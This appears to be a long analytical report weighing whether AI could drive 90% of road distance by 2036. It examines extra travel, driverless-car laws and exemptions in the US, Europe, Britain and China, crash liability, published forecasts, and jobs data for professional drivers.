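Extra travel can raise AI's share of distance even if people don't drive any less. If a household still drives 12,000 miles a year after buying a self-driving car, and the car covers another 7,200 miles on errands, airport pickups and trips for a grandmother who no longer drives, the household's total distance rises by 60%, as in Sacramento. AI then covers 7,200 of the 19,200 miles, or 37.5%.

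Growth of this kind can't bring AI's share of distance to 90% by itself. If a household still drove its 12,000 miles a year, the self-driving car would have to cover another 108,000, and total traffic would be ten times as heavy. People also have to hand over most of their existing driving. If the miles they hand over grow by 60%, they need to give up 85 of every 100, so that AI drives 136 miles and people drive 15. If those miles grow by only 27%, people need to give up about 88. Without any growth they would need to give up 90, so extra travel lowers the amount people must hand over by between two and five percentage points.

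In the first of these cases, total traffic would rise by 51%. Musk acknowledged in July 2026 that traffic will get worse. The Sacramento households added their miles while everyone else drove as usual, so they did not face the congestion that millions of similar households would create. That congestion would discourage some of the extra trips, and Harb and colleagues recommend that governments discourage or limit empty trips.

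The amount of extra travel also depends on whether people own the cars or hire them. In the household example, another mile in a privately owned Cybercab costs 15 cents, while another mile in a robotaxi costs the full fare. Someone who sold a car and paid $1 a mile would probably travel less than before. Congestion could still raise AI's share of distance, because half an hour in a queue deters a driver more than a passenger who can sleep.

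## Laws and permits for cars without a driver

Companies can already carry paying passengers in driverless cars in American states that account for about a third of the country's traffic. AI drives only about 0.01% of American distance by the narrow count, so the law isn't the reason the share is so low today. Permission is rarer elsewhere, and many of the approvals that made news in 2026 were for supervised FSD, which only the broad count includes.

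### What a driverless car needs permission for

Several separate sets of rules apply to a driverless car:

- Vehicle approval covers the car's construction. European authorities approve each new type before anyone can sell it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains.
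- Permission to operate covers where a car may run without a driver, and on what conditions. American states and Chinese cities make most of these decisions.
- Traffic law covers how the car must behave, and who answers for it if it runs a red light.
- Liability law covers who pays after a crash.

Supervised software raises few new questions about operation, traffic law or liability, because a licensed driver is still responsible. Tesla could therefore sell FSD to Americans without asking a regulator first, and a country's approval of it doesn't extend to cars with nobody at the wheel. News reports often fail to distinguish the two. WhichCar listed Arizona among the states that require a licensed driver behind the wheel, although Waymo has run driverless taxis in Phoenix for years. Tesla's Arizona permit required a human supervisor at the time, which may explain the mistake.

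### American states

Waymo carries passengers in at least six states: Arizona, California, Florida, Georgia, Tennessee and Texas. About 35% of American driving takes place in these states. Waymo operates in only small parts of each state, but in most of them it could expand a long way without a new law.

The conditions vary by state. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Texas required much less until 2026. In June, ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that a Waymo in Houston had tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another had driven into flood water. Under the new Texas law, companies need state authorisation, which the state can suspend, before they carry passengers or goods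 without a driver.

States are also writing rules for driverless lorries, despite public wariness and some lawsuits, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). In April, California created a way to get permits for them.

### Federal standards and the cap on exemptions

The federal standards were written on the assumption that every car would have a driver, so they require parts such as a brake pedal, mirrors and windscreen wipers. An ordinary car with added sensors still has all of these, so most robotaxis and driverless lorries on American roads need no exemption, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

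No federal standard covers how well the software drives. NHTSA acknowledged this in its July ruling on Zoox's robotaxi and added that it couldn't demand a higher level of safety from the software when deciding on an exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The agency can still investigate dangerous behaviour and oversee recalls.

Zoox needed the ruling because its car has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, so Zoox can deploy up to 5,000. If each drove 60,000 miles a year, together they would cover 300 million miles a year, or 0.009% of the distance driven in the United States. That is slightly less than all driverless cars in the country cover now.

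In 2017 and 2018, Congress considered one bill that would have raised the cap to 100,000 and another that would have raised it to at least 80,000, but passed neither, according to Reason Foundation's *Congress Should Modernize Regulatory Authorities to Support Automated Vehicle Development*. A newer draft would allow 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Even then, a company that deployed 90,000 cars a year and kept each for five years would have 450,000 in service. Those cars would cover 27 billion miles a year, or 0.8% of the distance driven in the United States, and ten such companies would reach 8%.

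Exemptions can therefore get a new design onto the road, but they can't bring AI anywhere near 90% of distance. To reach that share, companies would have to keep building cars with steering wheels, or NHTSA would have to finish rewriting its standards. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech (2026), the agency has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that people never drive, while keeping the same stopping distances, and making similar changes for wipers and gear displays. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for public comments on the brake proposal by 30 days, to 26 August. The old standards apply until the agency finishes rewriting them.

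NHTSA is also paying for a three-year project to develop the first standards for how well the software drives, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If the project finishes on time in mid-2029 and the agency needs two more years to write a rule, carmakers will know the federal test about four and a half years before the middle of Musk's deadline year. Until then, they can put cars on the road without passing a federal test of how well the software drives.

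### The Cybercab

Tesla hasn't asked for an exemption. It certified that the Cybercab meets every federal standard that applies to it, and began carrying passengers in a few Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars, and the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply.

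Later that month, NHTSA ordered Tesla to prove its case under oath, with $139 million at stake, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

Outsiders haven't seen Tesla's argument, but the Zoox ruling is a reason to doubt it. Like the Cybercab, Zoox's car has no steering wheel or pedals, and it needed exemptions from standards on brakes, lights and rear visibility. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab needs an exemption too, Tesla could deploy at most 2,500 a year. Even if the agency kept renewing the exemption and each car lasted five years, the fleet would reach only 12,500 Cybercabs. They would cover about 0.02% of the distance driven in America, compared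 with 18% if Tesla met its production target.

New standards could remove this obstacle in a few years. It doesn't affect Teslas with steering wheels, which would need no federal exemption for an unsupervised FSD update, though the update would still have to meet each state's rules.

### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create federal rules for driverless passenger cars and stop states and cities from banning them. A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, voted against it but expected the parties to agree eventually.

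Driverless lorries have much broader support. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would require manufacturers to document that their driverless lorries are at least as safe as those with a human driver, and would require a person to stay aboard school buses and lorries with dangerous loads, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

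The committee's bill has no equivalent rules for passenger cars. In August, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged that Congress was unlikely to pass any before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026), Transport Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress in July to lift the deployment caps and override conflicting state laws. Nearly all the passenger miles that AI would have to drive to reach 90% therefore still depend on separate decisions by fifty states.

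### Europe and supervised FSD

In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to approve supervised FSD. Under EU law, one country can provisionally approve technology that existing rules don't cover. Other countries can then recognise that approval, and member states can vote to extend it to the whole EU.

Seven more countries had followed by early October, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Finland and Italy have since joined them, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting. In late November, Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal* put the total at 12 of the 27 member states. EU-wide approval needs 15 states (55%), which together must represent 65% of the EU's population. The count is only a rough guide to the vote, because a government that allows the software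 at home doesn't have to support it across the EU.

The responsible committee has discussed FSD at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting, which officials have moved twice, is on 15 December, and the draft agenda includes a vote for the first time, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December Musk said he expected approval that month. In January he had expected it by February, according to National Business Daily.

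A yes vote would not change the narrow count, because cars with no driver need approval under a different EU regulation. That regulation, adopted in 2022, at first allowed only 1,500 cars of each type a year. National law then determines where they may run. Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, but no company there runs them on a scale close to that in the United States. Waymo said in August that it would start by mapping a German city and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

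On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global technical regulation for automated driving, along with changes to about 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without drivers. Inside Global Tech reported that the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK all supported the regulation. It sets common performance requirements and ways to assess them, so a carmaker could eventually design one system for many countries. It doesn't give anyone permission to operate driverless vehicles, and it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into a rule.

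### Britain, China and Israel

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The government planned to permit pilot taxi and bus services without drivers from spring 2026 and to bring the full law into force in the second half of 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, companies will have about eight years to build up their services before Musk's deadline.

In China, cities such as Beijing, Wuhan and Shenzhen issue permits for driverless taxis in set districts. National ministries control which car models may be sold with automated driving. In December 2025 the ministries approved the first two models with Level 3 systems, for limited stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing. Level 3 systems add only to the broad count. Tesla is waiting for approval of supervised FSD in China, and Musk hopes to get it this month.

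Israel passed a law in 2022 that lets companies test driverless vehicles with passengers under permits from the transport ministry. Musk's doubt about approval in Israel was about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which ordinary owners have only in the supervised version. Israel accounts for about 0.3% of the world's distance driven, so its decision has little effect on whether AI reaches 90%.

### Why governments refuse or delay

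Washington, DC, still requires a driver. Councilmember Charles Allen proposed allowing driverless services there and taxing them by the mile to pay for public transport and a fund for workers. His revised November bill capped each operator at 200 vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that the bill still stalled in committee that month over jobs and safety. If each car drove 63,000 miles a year, 200 robotaxis would cover 12.6 million miles. Traffic in the city totals roughly 3 billion miles a year, so reaching 90% would take more than 200 companies, each running 200 vehicles.

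In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City, because too few legislators supported it. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars, because they would take drivers' jobs.

In July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, Fischer reported. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Representative Kevin Mullin then introduced a bill that would let officials order driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours and give companies two minutes to comply. The federal government is also working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

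In Europe, the objections are to supervised FSD. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complained in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the whole EU might allow hands-off driving in cities based on a single national approval. Loupia (2026) reports in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* that officials also worry about speeding.

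Musk complains that governments hold Tesla back to protect their own industries. This complaint fits China best, since Chinese carmakers have sold similar driver assistance for city streets while Tesla waited. It fits Europe poorly, because two carmaking countries there have supported Tesla. Germany has the largest car industry in the EU, but Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that its transport minister called in October for fast approval of the software across the bloc. Italy, which also makes cars, approved it a month later.

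### Who pays after a crash

When supervised software is driving, the person in the driver's seat is normally responsible for a crash, but courts can divide the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot on, and ordered it to pay $243 million. Victims of a robotaxi crash can claim against the company that runs the car.

Liability for a crash is hard to assign when a driverless car is privately owned. The owner may have been asleep, the carmaker wrote the software, and the cause might be a camera that the owner never cleaned. Britain has settled much of this in advance. The insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the carmaker, and a company is legally responsible for how the car drives, not the person in the seat. American states mostly leave such cases to general negligence and product liability law, so carmakers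 can't yet predict what they would owe.

The number of claims would be manageable. At Waymo's rate in the Swiss Re study, driverless cars covering 90% of American distance would lead to about 240,000 injury claims a year, around a twelfth as many as human drivers would over the same distance. But a few software companies might have to pay for nearly all of them, and a company that expected large jury awards could decide to keep requiring customers to supervise their cars.

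### How much distance would have to open, and by when

The figures below are rough shares of the estimated 12 trillion miles driven worldwide. Those for the United States and Britain come from official traffic counts, and the others are partly estimated from the number of vehicles and their typical mileage.

| Country | Share of world distance | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | State by state, with large paid services in parts of some cities |
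| China | 21% | City by city, with large paid services in parts of some cities |
| Germany | 4% | Legal in approved areas since 2021 |
| India | 4% | Transport minister opposed |
| Japan | 4% | Legal with local permits since 2023 |
| France | 3% | Legal on set routes or zones since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | 3% | Pilots first, full law due in late 2027 |

The two countries with large driverless services account for about half of the distance driven worldwide, but the six American states where Waymo operates account for only a tenth.

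AI can't drive a larger share of distance than the law allows. If it drove 95% of the miles wherever it was allowed, about 95% of all distance would have to be open to it for it to reach 90% overall. New York, Illinois, New Jersey and Massachusetts together have about 11% of American traffic. If all four required a driver in 2036, AI couldn't reach 90% nationally by the narrow count, even if it drove every mile in the other 46 states. Washington, DC, has 0.1% of traffic, so requiring a driver there wouldn't affect the result. If India were the only country to refuse, 90% worldwide would still be possible, but AI would have to drive 94% of the distance everywhere else.

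Not all of this distance has to be legally open to driverless cars soon. On the S-shaped growth path to 90%, AI would drive 17% of American distance at the end of 2032, which the six states could accommodate if AI drove half of their traffic. The path passes 35% in autumn 2033, and by then other states would have to allow driverless cars even if AI did all the driving in those six. Worldwide, the United States and China would be enough until early 2034 on the same extreme assumption that AI did all the driving there.

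Those are the latest possible dates, but the practical deadlines are earlier. Carmakers would have to build most of the robotaxis for 2036 from late 2030 onwards, and few would build millions of cars for places that might not allow them. Nearly all American states, and countries with most of the world's traffic, would therefore need to allow robotaxis, or set a firm date for doing so, by about 2030. A government could permit the software update for private cars that already have the hardware as late as 2034.

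Laws can change quickly, so a refusal in 2026 is weak evidence that a government will still refuse in 2036. Allen sees an advantage in going second and learning from other cities, according to the Eno Center, and other governments may follow once they have several years of results from places like Phoenix. But attempts to raise the federal exemption cap have failed for nine years. Legal permission is also weak evidence that cars without a driver will become common, since Germany has allowed them for five years and still has no large service.

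Governments can also withdraw permission. California has only about a tenth of American traffic, but its freeway ban in November led Waymo to stop driverless freeway rides in every other state.

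## Forecasts by researchers, companies and forecasting groups

Recent forecasts by banks, consultancies, researchers and forecasting panels are far below Musk's 90%. Converted to share of distance, most put driverless vehicles below 1% in 2030 and below 5% in 2035. A 2017 report by the think tank RethinkX comes closest to his figure, but it predicted 95% by 2030, which will almost certainly be wrong.

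### An expert panel's forecasts for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys 339 AI experts from industry, universities and policy groups every month. It also asks members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In summer 2025 it asked what share of American ride-hailing trips, such as those people book through Uber, would be in cars at Level 4 or above. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the median answers:

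| Group | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |

The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their forecasts for 2030 ran from 10% to 40%.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his own forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from the panel's estimate that the driverless share was 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

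So far the superforecasters look closer than the experts. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024, so the 0.27% share implies roughly 56 million ride-hailing trips a week nationwide. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week in October 2026 would be about 0.9% of that total, or slightly less if the market has grown. Driverless cars would need to give about eight times as many rides to reach the experts' 7% next year, and about two and a half times as many to reach Mayland's 2.2%.

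### Converting trips into distance

Ride-hailing is a small part of American driving. TD Securities' *Autonomous Vehicles* estimates the market at $59 billion in 2025 and forecasts growth of about 8% a year, which would make it $87 billion in 2030. At Litman's figure of about $2 a mile, that would pay for 43 billion miles. He also notes that more than 40% of ride-hailing travel is without a passenger. Including those miles raises the total to about 72 billion, or 2% of the distance Americans will drive that year. This is consistent with *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026), which puts ride-hailing's usual share of traffic in single digits.

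The experts' forecast of 20% of ride-hailing trips is therefore about 0.4% of distance, and the superforecasters' 8% is less than 0.2%. Both are below the 0.6% required at the end of 2030 on the slower-starting path to 90%. The comparison is a little unfair because the panel's question excluded private self-driving cars. But even if every US ride-hailing trip were driverless in 2030, robotaxis would cover only about 2% of distance.

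Public forecasting sites offer little evidence about Musk's prediction. A play-money market listed beside *Which company will facilitate the greatest number of autonomous vehicle rides* gave a 35% chance that driverless rides would outnumber human-driven ones in the United States by the start of 2030. The market appears to date from 2024. Even if driverless rides did become the majority, they would account for only about 1% of distance driven.

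### Banks, consultancies and companies

Most of the other forecasts come from firms with a financial interest in the subject. Banks can earn fees when robotaxi companies raise money, and consultancies sell carmakers advice on how to prepare for self-driving cars.

Goldman Sachs expects the United States to have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with 8% of the ride-hailing market, and about 25,000 driverless lorries. If each robotaxi drove 60,000 miles a year, together they would cover 0.06% of American distance, much less than the 0.16% expected from 8% of ride-hailing. The fleet size and market share are hard to reconcile because Goldman Sachs also expects $7 billion in revenue, or $200,000 per car. At $3 a mile, each car would have to carry passengers for 67,000 miles a year, twice as far as Waymo's cars do in California.

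Analysts at Macquarie, an Australian bank, expect the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2030 and 3 million in 2035, according to GMT8 Press' *The global fleet of self-driving taxis is expected to exceed 3 million* (2026). The fleet would have to multiply by 2.35 each year until 2030, then by about 1.4 each year until 2035.

The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. BCG, a consultancy that worked on the forecast, repeats it in *Autonomous Vehicles*. A number of cities can't be reliably converted into a share of distance driven, but even 80 cities of ten million people each would hold only about a tenth of the world's population.

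Forecasts for private cars are even lower. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility, which sells forecasts to carmakers, ruled out widespread self-driving for the next decade and expected that very few personal cars sold by 2035 would have even limited Level 4 systems. Goldman Sachs forecasts that about 2.5% of new cars sold worldwide in 2030 will have Level 4 systems.

*China's L3 autonomous driving adoption tipped to top 35% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a much higher forecast, over 35% by 2030, but for Level 3, which belongs only in the broad count. If the 35% refers to new cars and Level 3 sales rise steadily from almost nothing in 2026, about 22 million Chinese cars will have Level 3 by the end of 2030. If each car travels 10,000 miles a year and uses the system for a third of that distance, Level 3 would drive about 3% of China's distance.

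The other conversions in the table assume 60,000 miles a year for a robotaxi, 150,000 for a driverless lorry and 12,000 for a private car. McKinsey's revenue figure is converted at $1 a mile, as in the discussion of fares.

| Forecaster | Made | Quantity | Place | Year | Value | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, experts | 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing trips | US | 2030 | 20% | 0.4% |
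| Murphy and colleagues, superforecasters | 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing trips | US | 2030 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | Undated | Robotaxis | US | 2030 | 35,000 | 0.06% to 0.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | Undated | Driverless lorries | US | 2030 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| Goldman Sachs | Undated | Level 4 share of new cars | World | 2030 | 2.5% | At most 0.6% |
| Li | Oct 2026 | Level 3 adoption | China | 2030 | Over 35% | About 3%, broad count only |
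| Macquarie | Feb 2026 | Robotaxis | World | 2035 | 3 million | 1.5% |
| McKinsey | 2026 | Robotaxi revenue | World | 2035 | Up to $430 billion | Up to 4% |
| World Economic Forum | 2025 | Cities with many robotaxis | World | 2035 | 40 to 80 | No fair conversion |
| Litman | April 2026 | Share of travel | Not stated | 2030s | 1% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Musk | May 2026 | Share of distance | Not stated | 2036 | 90% | 90% |

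### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each forecaster counts, because even a large share of ride-hailing is a tiny share of distance.

Forecasters also disagree about who will own the cars. Most of the banks' forecasts cover only robotaxis, so they would not include the effect of a sudden change such as Tesla releasing unsupervised FSD to its customers. Litman expects many suburban and rural households to own self-driving cars, because sharing usually saves money only for people who drive less than about 6,000 miles a year. The Oliver Wyman Forum, part of a consultancy, expects personal vehicles to fall from 66% of the world's travel mix in 2023 to just under half in 2035, which is far more private driving than RethinkX expected.

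Price assumptions matter just as much. Macquarie estimates that passengers will spend between $80 billion and $465 billion on robotaxis in 2035, or about $27,000 to $155,000 per car if the fleet is 3 million. TD Securities thinks driverless cars should provide only 10% to 20% of ride-hailing trips in the near to medium term. Demand varies a lot during the day, so a company that bought enough robotaxis for the busiest hour would have many sitting idle at other times. Human drivers bring their own cars and can stop working when demand falls. The 10% to 20% limit would matter less if robotaxis became cheap enough for companies to leave some parked.

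Some forecasters expect growth to compound, while others expect companies to add cities at a steady pace. One member of the expert panel assumed that Waymo's fleet would grow 2.3-fold a year, from 1,500 cars to 104,000 at the end of 2030, and forecast a share of 18% of ride-hailing trips. (This panellist also assumed 13.6 rides per car per day, which should give a share of about 10%.) Another panellist expected linear growth because Waymo has to adapt its technology to each region, down to individual intersections.

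Permission to operate matters most to forecasts that assume compounding growth. Mayland says that a single year without growth, for example after a serious accident, would change his forecast dramatically. If the annual doubling he assumes paused for one year, his forecast for 2030 would fall from 17.3% to 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median.

### Whether faster AI progress has moved forecasters

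Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel again rated AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Since the previous summer, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may still be too cautious. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of the year the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person three to four hours. A model passed three hours before the survey closed.

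Forecasts about driving show much less sign of a change. The first question the institute repeated from that opening survey was the one about AI's impact, so the figures for driverless trips still date from 2025. McKinsey's *Where to next*, a survey of industry experts, found that expected dates had slipped by one to two years since 2023, and that the experts now expect large-scale robotaxi service in 2030. Goldman Sachs cut its forecast for Level 4 from about 3.5% of new car sales to 2.5%, even though its analyst Mark Delaney thinks better AI will help the industry.

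People closer to the industry are more optimistic. Biswas, of the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, writes that new AI designs are shortening the time it takes to launch a service and lowering its cost. Ang (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* that on 2 December Liu Xuan, a vice-president of DeepRoute.ai, a Chinese company that sells self-driving technology, called the technology "mature enough". Liu added that it still needs more data to deal with rare situations.

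Better AI could improve the driving without putting self-driving cars on the road much sooner. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to expand city by city and deal with one regulator at a time. Events in 2026 fit this comparison well, since Waymo paused freeway driving for a second time in November despite better AI.

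### RethinkX's forecast of 95%

In May 2017, James Arbib, a technology investor, and Tony Seba, who taught at Stanford, published RethinkX's report *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*. They forecast that by 2030, "within 10 years of regulatory approval", 95% of American passenger miles would be in company-owned, self-driving electric cars that people hired by the ride.

RethinkX's *ReThinking Transportation* predicted that cheap rides would cause the shift to self-driving fleets. A private car covers about 10,000 miles a year, while a fleet car would cover 100,000, so its purchase price would be spread over ten times as many miles. Electric cars would last 500,000 miles, and perhaps a million by 2030. They would also need less fuel and repair, and there would be no driver to pay.

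Rides would then cost four to ten times less per mile than buying and running a new car, and less than running a car the household already owned. The argument depends on the second comparison, because it gives people a reason to give up a working car before it wears out. Automotive Fleet reported that the average family would save more than $5,600 a year. As people sold their cars, fleets would grow and rides would get even cheaper, while carmakers would lose most of their customers.

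The forecast's figures are roughly consistent. Electric Cars Report (2017) gives a 2030 fleet of 44 million cars, with 60%, or 26 million, driving themselves. At 100,000 miles each, these would cover 2.6 trillion miles. If the other 18 million cars covered 10,000 miles each, AI would drive about 94% of the distance in passenger cars, so this forecast can be compared almost directly with Musk's. But the report also expected 6 trillion passenger miles a year (Gardner Web). To provide 95% of them, the self-driving cars would have to carry an average of more than two people over all their miles, including those driven empty.

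| RethinkX's step | Due | What has happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators approve driverless cars | About 2020 | Some states allow them, others don't |
| Rides cost 4 to 10 times less than a new car | Early 2020s | Rides cost nearly 5 times more |
| Fleet cars cover 100,000 miles a year | 2020s | At most 63,000 at Waymo in California |
| Passenger vehicles fall from 247 million to 44 million | 2030 | 295 million light vehicles in 2025, and rising |
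| Self-driving electric cars are 60% of the fleet | 2030 | About 5,000 cars, or 0.002% |
| They provide 95% of passenger miles | 2030 | Driverless cars cover 0.01% of vehicle miles |

The price comparison uses $2 a mile for ordinary ride-hailing, a panel member's estimate that Waymo cost 30% to 40% more in 2025, and 57 cents a mile for the new car in the Austin example. Americans would have to take about 250 million vehicles off the road in four years to meet the fleet forecast, compared with about 12 million a year now.

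Some regulators approved driverless cars on time, but the forecast failed because the rides never became cheap. As a result, nobody has yet tested whether cheap rides would persuade Americans to give up their cars. Cheap rides might still do so, and Musk's forecast depends on a similar change if robotaxis are to do most of the driving.

RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service* now predicts the 95% within ten years of regulatory approval, without mentioning 2030. The forecast date is still 2030 if the ten years started in 2020, when paying passengers could first ride in driverless cars in Phoenix. If they start only when the whole country allows driverless cars, the forecast has no date yet.

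### Other forecasts from the 2010s

In April 2017 BCG forecast that shared self-driving electric cars could drive about a quarter of American miles by 2030, according to METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017). BCG expected these cars mainly in large cities, so its forecast was far more cautious than RethinkX's. It was still much too optimistic, because driverless miles would now have to grow sevenfold every year to reach a quarter by 2030.

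The Swiss bank UBS simulated taxis in New York City. It forecast in 2019 that by 2030 fares could fall by more than 80% and robotaxis could become a $2 trillion market (Automotive Fleet's *Uber, Lyft Fares Predicted to Fall 80% by 2030* (2019)). New York still has no driverless taxi service. McKinsey's highest figure for 2035 is about a fifth of UBS's figure for 2030.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in 2015 that his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019. Litman writes that in 2019 Urmson forecast "hundreds or maybe thousands" of them within five years. The second forecast was correct, since Waymo alone had several hundred in 2024.

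The roboticist Rodney Brooks made some of the most cautious predictions with specific dates. In January 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, so he was at least eight years too pessimistic, unless Waymo's use of remote assistance means the service doesn't count as driverless.

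AI researchers did better on the narrower question of when AI would be able to drive a lorry. Their median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) was 2027, and driverless lorries already carry freight on some American motorways. Raquel Urtasun, then at Uber, was also right in 2017, though this was easier because she gave no date. She said that self-driving was "fairly close" on a small set of roads but that nobody had a system reliable enough to work everywhere.

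### How much agreement is worth

The least accurate forecasts from the 2010s were about how much driving AI would take over. Some forecasts of what the technology could do were too optimistic, some were too pessimistic, and some were accurate. Musk's 90% prediction is about how much driving AI will do, and forecasters with no stake in Tesla have also tended to expect widespread AI driving too early.

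Today's forecasters agree on low numbers, but their forecasts are not independent. Mayland used a Goldman Sachs analysis, BCG's forecast is also the World Economic Forum's, and nearly everyone extrapolates from Waymo. If Waymo is a poor guide to how fast other companies can grow, most of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Forecasters who remember the predictions of 2017 may also have overcorrected, as Brooks did.

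For Musk to be right, these forecasts would have to be far too low. It would take 180 million robotaxis to drive 90% of the world's distance on their own, 60 times Macquarie's figure for 2035. Self-driving private cars could make up part of the difference, but S&P and Goldman Sachs expect few of those either. If the expert panel is right about 2030, BCG's forecast of a quarter of American miles will also have been wrong by a factor of about 60, but too high rather than too low.

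## Employment and earnings data for people who drive for a living

The United States has about 4.8 million jobs driving lorries, delivery vans, buses or taxis, and there is little sign yet that driverless vehicles have reduced that number. The clearest effect on pay is in Wuhan, China, where researchers found that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' income by 10.9%. In American cities with robotaxis, hourly pay fell at first, but the newest figures are mixed. Other changes in ride-hailing are large enough to explain either result.

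### How many people drive for a living

The American counts come from four Bureau of Labor Statistics pages: *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, *Bus Drivers*, and *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. The taxi figures are for 2025 and the others for 2024.

| Vehicle | US jobs | Median pay | Work besides driving |
|---|---|---|---|
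| Heavy lorries | 2,235,100 | $57,440 | Securing the load, inspecting the trailer, sometimes unloading |
| Delivery vans and light lorries | 1,531,300 | $42,770 | Loading, carrying parcels, taking payment, selling |
| Buses | 546,100 | $48,370 | Helping passengers, keeping order |
| Taxis, ride-hailing cars, shuttles and limousines | 455,700 | $37,960 | Luggage, wheelchair lifts, cleaning |
| Total | 4,768,200 | | |

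Long-distance lorry drivers and taxi drivers mainly drive. Delivery drivers also carry parcels from the van to the door, which self-driving software can't do. About 70% of bus drivers work on school buses, where they also look after the children.

The table leaves out most people who drive for Uber or Lyft. The Bureau counts 204,200 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, of whom about 176,000 are self-employed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Businesses are Key Contributors to Gig Activities and Economic Growth Nationally* (2025) reports 1,355,360 self-employed people in the taxi and limousine trade in 2023, nearly eight times as many. The Census figure includes anyone who took in at least $1,000 that year, including people who drove on only a few weekends. Average revenue for everyone in the Census count was about $29,400, before fuel and other costs.

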